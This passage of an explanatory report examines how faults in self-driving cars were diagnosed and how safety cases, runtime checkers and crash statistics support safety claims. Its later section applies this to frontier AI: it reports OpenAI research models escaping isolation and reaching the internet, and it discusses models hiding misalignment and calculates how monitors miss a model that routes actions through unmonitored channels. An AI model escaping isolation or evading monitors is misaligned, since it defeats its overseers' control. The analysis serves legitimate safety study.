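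The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where it would go. The prediction used the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was typically to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software made a new prediction without using the object's earlier positions.

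The car's log of the last six seconds shows the effect:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
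| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car reported no sensor or system failure. Its classifier never identified the woman as a pedestrian, but that mistake need not have been fatal. The sensors had measured her position repeatedly as she walked from the left towards the car's lane, and those measurements were useful for predicting her path however she was classified. The software discarded them each time her classification changed. This was an interface error because the hand-off between classifying an object and predicting its path worked as designed but lost correct information.

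But the lost history can't be the whole explanation. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had up to 1.1 seconds of history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Either that was too little history, or the software gave more weight to the goal attached to the label. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

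A better prediction would have helped even quite late. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. From about 45 mph, the car would need roughly 42 metres to stop. When the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away, so it could have stopped in time if it had begun braking almost at once. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres away.

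Another written rule then delayed braking for most of that distance. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber said it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The software gave no alert during the delay, and the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

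The car was a modified Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, its system avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The decision to remove this safeguard therefore also came from a problem at the interface between two systems.

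Investigators could reconstruct all this because the software had recorded its intermediate outputs. Video and braking data alone would have shown only that the car detected something ahead and braked too late. The recorded classifications and predicted paths let the NTSB identify the unstable labels, the discarded history and the braking delay as separate problems, and Uber could then change each one. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history after reclassifying it, no longer delayed braking, and braked to reduce the force of unavoidable collisions. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

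Uber also replayed the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history helped. Engineers could run a similar replay on an end-to-end car, since it needs only the sensor data, but Uber's engineers learned which rules to change from the log of classifications.

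None of this helped the operator, because the tablet beside her displayed the route and the car's movement but not the changing classifications. Even if it had, she could hardly have interpreted labels that changed several times a second. The rule that discarded an object's history was also available to Uber's engineers before the crash. A reviewer could have asked what would happen to an object whose label kept changing, but the NTSB found that Uber's procedures for assessing risk were inadequate.

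NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's design relied on the operator to catch the software's errors, but NTSB blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

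### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned both reports and redacted parts of the technical one, so Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favorably as possible.

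The taxi had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding, but it did not consider whether two other road users might collide. This is a clearer interface error than Uber's, because both predictions were good but no part of the system combined them. A human driver who saw the same thing might well have slowed down.

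After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking at that moment, but it sent the brake command about half a second later. In its public summary of the findings, Cruise still wrote that the taxi had "unavoidably" struck her.

The worst of the harm may have come after the collision, when the taxi tried to pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a "Collision Detection Subsystem" that determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem classified this frontal collision as a side impact and signaled the car to pull over. The car started moving again about a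 twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before remote staff could assess the scene.

Koopman attributes the wrong classification partly to the subsystem's reliance on tracking data from just before the impact. By then the car's body was blocking much of the lidar's view of her, and the software had last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds earlier. A map error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

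Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car pulled over because a written rule worked as intended on a wrong input, much as the hypothetical refund agent pays whenever its model wrongly returns "eligible". A rule requiring the car to wait for remote staff after any collision with a possible pedestrian would have depended far less on correct classification.

Having a separate subsystem helped Cruise diagnose the fault. Within about three weeks, it had searched its driving data, run simulations and worked out the conditions in which the fault could recur. It then changed the subsystem and said the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. In its original *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the old version could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing would be very slow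 to find a fault that rare.

However, the recall covered only what the car did after a collision, not the missed warning or the late braking. Nor did it address Koopman's complaint that the taxi had more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. NHTSA had opened an investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA noted that the cars had tried to avoid all five collisions and repeated Cruise's description of the defect. It then closed the case because of the recall and Cruise's shutdown, without ruling on whether the cars had been careful enough. A fault in a named component is easier to fix, but it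 can draw attention away from problems elsewhere.

Cruise's handling of the evidence mattered as much as the evidence. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still dragging the pedestrian, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's conduct and did not establish an intent to deceive, but blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

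### Causes in Waymo's recall reports

Outsiders usually have far less information than the NTSB had in Tempe. Waymo's cars also produce readable intermediate outputs, but the company keeps the logs. The public gets a recall report of a few pages, with a field for a "description of the cause". In Waymo's reports on gates and chains, school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction, that field is empty or marked "NR", for "not reported". The description of the defect is sometimes more informative.

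Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, without specifying whether perception or planning was at fault. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo had finished updating the software in December 2024, more than four months before it decided to hold a recall.

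Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that, on 20 April 2026, detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and kept going. Its perception system had therefore registered the hazard, but an outsider can't tell whether the planner had a bad rule, had learned a bad response, or had received too low an estimate of the depth. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

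Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is much more specific. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

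The school-bus fault was probably another interface error. The older feature had not caused the problem before, and the new prediction method may well have been better in general, but combining them caused the fault. Ullrich and colleagues argue that fixed interfaces let engineers update one module without verifying the whole system again. The fault shows the limits of this approach, because a module can keep sending data in the same format while the content changes enough to trigger a rule in another module.

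Knowing about the separate parts seems to have helped Waymo's engineers. The first known incident was on 22 September. The engineers identified the interaction in October, and all affected cars had new software by 17 November. The new version prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

Waymo put this explanation under "description of the defect" and left the cause field blank, so a blank field doesn't mean a company has no explanation. Cruise also wrote "NR" in its report on the San Francisco crash, although it had identified the subsystem responsible. It did the same in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, on errors in predicting how articulated vehicles would move, and in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, on unexpected braking. Cruise fixed the braking by updating perception, prediction and planning together, so outsiders can't tell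 from the repair which was at fault. They also can't check such accounts against the logs, so they have to take them largely on trust.

### What happened after the fixes

Waymo found a specific mechanism behind the school-bus incidents and removed it, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. Bus-mounted cameras recorded the violations in Austin, Texas. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the school district reported 19 violations, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 to reassure it about software updates. Those five might not show that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Waymo announced the recall in December and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But by late January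 Austin had documented 23 violations, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix had been adequate. Citing the agency's filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The public version of the filing does not show the total. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

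This doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If NHTSA's count covered that whole period, most incidents could have come after the fix even if the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. The later incidents may also have different causes, which NHTSA has yet to determine. An absence of citations since March is weak evidence that the fix worked, because a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. To judge the fix, outsiders would need to know how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses and how often they drove past them, both before and after the fix.

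The trouble with freeway construction zones lasted longer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes six incidents in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to issue a recall. It wrote that its cars might enter construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

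These explanations call for different repairs. Engineers need to change the car's priorities if it recognises the zone but gives more weight to another hazard, but that won't help if it doesn't recognise the zone. According to Waymo's amended report of July 2026, the update improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also took steps to keep its cars out of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Making every plausible repair at once was sensible for safety, but it meant that nobody could tell from the result which explanation was right.

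Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update four days later. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 10 November, another car drove briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. As of late November, it had no final fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

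The June update may have failed to remove the original fault, or the autumn incidents may have had another cause. Engineers can replay a known case to confirm that they have fixed it, but this doesn't confirm that they have fixed the behaviour in general, because construction zones vary. A zone may have a sign on a ramp, a line of cones, or workers and vehicles in the road, and software that handles the recorded cases correctly may still miss the next arrangement.

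The simplest measure, a ban on freeway driving, did stop the incidents. The ban is an explicit rule that doesn't depend on the car recognising a construction zone, and California could impose it without knowing which component was at fault. Waymo had done much the same for flooded roads. But the ban also blocks every freeway trip that would have gone safely, so it allows time for a diagnosis without removing the need for one.

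Waymo filed another recall at the same time as the one for closed lanes, this one after a collision at an intersection. The car had followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car may have stopped taking the officer's instruction into account once it could no longer see the officer. That would resemble Uber's system discarding an object's history and Cruise's losing track of a pedestrian, but the public description is too brief to establish this.

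### The comparison with Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a natural contrast because it has been end-to-end since version 12. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian in November 2023, before Tesla released version 12 to the public. A year after opening that investigation, NHTSA opened another, following dozens of reports that the cars had broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. Both investigations began with what the cars had done and in what conditions, as did NHTSA's investigations of Cruise and Waymo, so this starting point reveals little about the effect of Tesla's design.

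After a crash involving a car driven by an end-to-end network, investigators can still examine the video, the steering and braking commands, and the driver's actions. These might show that the camera was facing into the sun, that the car did not slow down, and that the driver did not intervene. Investigators would find it harder to tell whether the network had failed to detect a pedestrian or had detected her and predicted that she would stay on the kerb. If the network produced a list of detected objects, the list would be evidence, but not proof, of which had happened.

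Engineers could also remove the glare from the video and rerun the network to see whether the car would brake. This would show whether the glare mattered, but not where in the network the failure occurred. Tesla might not need to know that, since it could train the network on more examples of glare. It would then have to show that retraining had not made the network worse at something else. Waymo's school-bus fault suggests that developers of modular systems also have to check for this when they make changes.

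These cases don't support a firm conclusion about the two designs, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Uber's car was a prototype with a paid operator, Waymo's and Cruise's taxis had nobody at the wheel, and Tesla's customers are supposed to supervise the car themselves. When a driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, there is no crash investigation that might have exposed a fault. Disclosure also varies a great deal. The public knows far more about Uber's software than about Waymo's because the NTSB obtained and published the data, not because Uber's design was easier to read.

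Nobody replayed any of these crashes under both designs. Uber's rerun of the Tempe data suggests how such a test could work. Researchers could feed the same recording to a modular system and an end-to-end one, ask independent engineers to find the fault in each, and compare how often they were right and how long they took. The recording would be a fair test only until one of the systems would have steered or braked differently from the original car. After that, the researchers would need a simulator.

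## What a safety case can use

Before a car carries anyone, regulators and companies have to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers usually set out their reasons for thinking it is in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

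The best-known standard for such arguments about self-driving cars is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, who later reconstructed the Cruise crash, was its principal author. The standard requires developers to make claims about the car's safety, argue for each one from evidence, and have an independent assessor review the result. After launch, they must keep measuring whether the claims still hold. The standard doesn't prescribe a design, a number of test miles or a pass mark.

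Consider a single function, stopping for a pedestrian. A small safety case for it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the case | Content | Evidence | A possible challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On dry streets, at up to 30 mph, the car stops before reaching a pedestrian who has been in its lane since she was 30 metres ahead | The three claims below | A child may run out from between parked cars only 10 metres ahead |
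| Perception | Reports the pedestrian correctly in at least 99% of frames, at 20 frames a second | Tests on labelled recordings | Few recordings may show people pushing bicycles |
| Planning | Orders full braking after half a second of unbroken reports | Code review and simulation | The simulated reports may never have gaps |
| Brakes | Reach 7 m/s² within 0.2 seconds | Track tests | The test cars may have had new tyres |

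Simple arithmetic connects the top claim to the other three. At 30 mph, the car travels 13.4 metres a second. It covers 9.4 metres in the 0.7 seconds before the brakes reach full strength, ignoring any slowing in that time. It then needs 13.4² / (2 × 7), or 12.8 metres, to stop. The total is 22.2 metres, which leaves 7.8 metres to spare.

Reviewers can challenge the evidence, the claim or the argument. If they challenge the evidence, developers can collect more, such as more recordings of people with bicycles. Reviewers could use the child between parked cars to challenge the top claim, which could be true and still not cover her. The developers would then need to add a claim about how fast the car may drive past parked cars. Reviewers could challenge the argument by pointing out that something else could stop the car from braking in time, even if all three lower claims are true.

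### When every module meets its specification

Modules make a safety case much easier to build. Engineers can test perception on millions of frames without driving anywhere, and the brake supplier can test the brakes without knowing how the planner works. If the developers replace the brakes, they can keep the evidence about perception.

But the example's argument has a gap. Suppose perception misses a frame just as the planner's half-second count is about to finish. The count restarts, and the car travels another 6.7 metres, which is within the margin. If perception misses another frame half a second later, the count restarts again. By the time the brakes reach full strength, the pedestrian is 7.2 metres away, and the car hits her at about 20 mph.

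Perception missed two frames in a minute of driving, an accuracy of 99.8%, which is better than its specification required. The planner and the brakes also met their specifications. But the planner's design relied on reports arriving without gaps, and perception's specification didn't require that. Uber's prediction software in Tempe similarly relied on stable labels that it didn't get.

Once engineers notice such an assumption, they can add it to the case as a claim, test it on recordings, and monitor whether it holds on the road. They could also redesign the planner to tolerate a missed frame. This is the main advantage of modules for a safety case, but it depends on someone noticing the assumption. Mobileye's mathematical argument for modules had the same weakness, because it assumed that the system would almost never fail while every module worked properly.

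The developer of an end-to-end system can also write a structured case, splitting the top claim by situation instead of by component. The case might make separate claims about night driving, rain and school zones, and support each with tests of the whole car. It would have no hand-offs between modules that someone could overlook. Koopman considers end-to-end learning "dangerous for safety", but grants that it removes programmers' mistakes and labelling errors if there is ample training data, according to *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, by the journalist Junko Yoshida. A failed test, however, is hard to diagnose. Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden told Yoshida that finding the fault in an end-to-end system becomes "just short of impossible", and that it is difficult to work out which kinds of data cause it to malfunction.

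Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion (combining the data from different sensors) and planning, but trains them together. Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch's mobility business, said that the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training. This may well improve the driving, but it complicates a safety case. If training can change what a signal between two blocks means, evidence about the old signal may not apply to the new one. When an audience member asked Pillin how interpretable the interface was, he gave no clear answer.

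### Arguing from miles driven

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by counting crashes. If a type of crash happens at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For example, 200 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

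That would not be enough to show that the car is as safe as a human driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles they used for American drivers. This would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

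Large fleets have made it practical to drive the first of these distances. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports that its cars were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024). These counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

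Three serious crashes are enough for a useful comparison. With three events instead of none, the 95% upper bound is about 7.75/*n*, or 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 21. Chance can't explain a gap that large, although differences in how crashes are counted for the two rates might explain some of it.

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the same types of road. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. For crashes causing any injury, it raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries. Its methods come from an earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in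 which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers over 56.7 million miles.

The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures don't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo relies on police reports to count serious injuries and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics.

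An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports this overall. It analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but a higher rate in one of them, Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and exclude crashes that hurt nobody.

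A bigger problem for a safety case is that the car's software keeps changing. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives new software every eight weeks, so each version drives 32 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times RAND's figure for human drivers. A tighter bound requires counting miles driven by earlier versions, and an argument that the new version is similar enough to justify counting them.

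A modular design can support that argument if an update changes only one module. But Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a new prediction method triggered an older feature, so engineers also need evidence that the old modules still work with the new one. Retraining an end-to-end network may change any part of its behaviour. Koopman told Yoshida that if Waymo switched to end-to-end learning, the result would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who said the old safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim".

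Waymo uses its crash record more defensibly. Before releasing a version of its software, it uses its safety case and approval process to argue that the version is safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check that process, and good results give some reason to trust the next approval. This is a reasonable way to judge releases on average, but it can't rule out a bad one, and Waymo's process did approve the software that drove past school buses.

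### A separate checker

Engineers can also leave the planner unchanged and add a second program that checks every path it proposes. If a path breaks a written limit, the checker rejects it and the car uses a safer one.

Mobileye has published a set of such limits, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

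d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* the speed of the one ahead. The following car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 40 metres.

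Engineers can prove that a car won't hit the car ahead if it keeps a specified minimum gap and brakes as required when the gap gets too small. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so a checker for these rules could strengthen the safety case for an end-to-end car as much as for a modular one.

The checker relies on perception for the speed and distance of the car ahead. If perception places that car at 45 metres when it is at 35, the checker will approve a path that breaks the limit. If perception misses the car, the checker has nothing to compare the path with.

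A checker that relies on the same perception as the planner can lose most of its benefit. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions, and the checker accepts one dangerous path in 1,000. If these errors are independent, the car follows a dangerous path once in 10 million decisions. If instead a fifth of the dangerous paths come from objects that perception missed, the checker accepts all of those. The car then follows a dangerous path about once in 50,000 decisions, or 200 times as often, even though the proof about the minimum gap is still correct.

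A checker with its own sensors and detection software would share fewer failures with the planner, though heavy snow might still cause both to fail. It would also have to avoid false alarms and have a safe action to take after rejecting a path. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can be dangerous in a freeway lane. After its collision in San Francisco, Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to get it safely out of traffic.

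Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every path the main system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

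These descriptions are compatible, but they support different claims. If ordinary code compares a path with a braking limit, engineers can prove that it never accepts a path over the limit. They can only measure how often a learned model correctly judges whether a path obeys a police officer's signals. An outside assessor would therefore need to know which checks are learned, and also how independent the layer is of the main system's perception. Waymo has said elsewhere that it uses its main model's readable descriptions of the scene to check the car's output, so the layer and the main system probably share at least some perception errors.

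The layer evidently did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026. A checker can enforce a rule against entering a closed lane only if something in the car detects that the lane is closed. The fact-checking code that Jain and colleagues added to an end-to-end planner had the same limitation.

Waymo nevertheless considers such a layer essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said that purely end-to-end designs fall below the company's safety standard at the scale of Waymo's fleet, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Waymo has not published the tests behind Thirumalai's statement, so outsiders can't tell how far short the end-to-end systems fell, or whether adding a checker brought them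 up to the standard.

### Safety cases for AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have started to borrow these methods. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The same month, Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argued that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

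OpenAI went further in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's four layers of protection are training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does.

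An explicit control structure can support claims about isolation and stopping better than claims about the model's intentions. For example, OpenAI says it can halt the output of a research model within 35 seconds of an order. The mechanism is in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Engineers can test this claim by ordering a halt and timing how long it takes.

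Claims about isolation also depend on assumptions, and some of OpenAI's proved false. In July 2026, one of its research models broke out of its isolated environment and into another company's systems. On 20 September, another model found a weakness in the network configuration and gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet.

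OpenAI relies most on isolation during research, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so the safety case has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on learned classifiers, although monitoring continues. An explicit structure therefore contributes least to the case at this stage, when the model has the most opportunity to do damage.

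Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) is a tree of eight claims with sub-claims. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. The four arguments for this third claim are individually weaker, and two support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

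Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Here, much of the support is that severe misalignment has not been seen in earlier models or in tests. That is good evidence only if the first claim is true and the models could not have hidden their misalignment. A planner and a checker that share the same perception have a similar problem, because one error can mislead both. A workflow or a set of permissions cannot establish whether a model is hiding something.

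A control structure is more useful for the fifth and sixth claims, which are about limiting harm if a model misbehaves. One argument for the fifth is that a misbehaving model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors it, so Anthropic would probably detect at least one and respond. Code can help by forcing the model's actions through monitored channels.

Closing unmonitored channels matters far more if the model is trying to avoid detection. Suppose a model makes five harmful attempts, 90% of its actions go through monitored channels, and the monitor recognises 20% of the harmful actions in those channels. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%. Monitoring every channel raises this to only 67%, while doubling the monitor's recognition rate raises it to 89%. But the monitor would never catch a model that deliberately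 used only unmonitored channels.

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

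Their review was less thorough than the independent assessment that UL 4600 requires for a car. They called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the section on AI systems automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

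If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, that part of the case will weaken as they improve. Developers could try to replace it with claims that engineers can test, about isolation, monitoring and limits on what a model may do. Engineers will need to repeat those tests, because a more capable model may get around controls that held against an earlier one.

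## How well people read rules and transparent models

A safety case can include a proof about an agent's rules, but the people who approve it still have to understand those rules and judge whether they are the right ones. Researchers have tested how well people do this with simple robots, price models and short programs, though not with LLM agents. People can often work out what a clear rule or model will do in a single case, but they are much worse at finding the cases where it goes wrong.

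### Rules written in temporal logic

Engineers sometimes write a robot's rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measured quantities may change over time. It uses G ("globally") for a condition that must hold throughout a period and F ("finally") for one that must hold at least once during it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) quote a formula from earlier research, which says of three measurements *z*, *v* and *y*:

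(φ₁ and φ₂) or (not φ₁ and φ₃), where

- φ₁ = G[470, 491] (*z* < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473, 490] (*v* ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473, 491] (*y* < 10.54)

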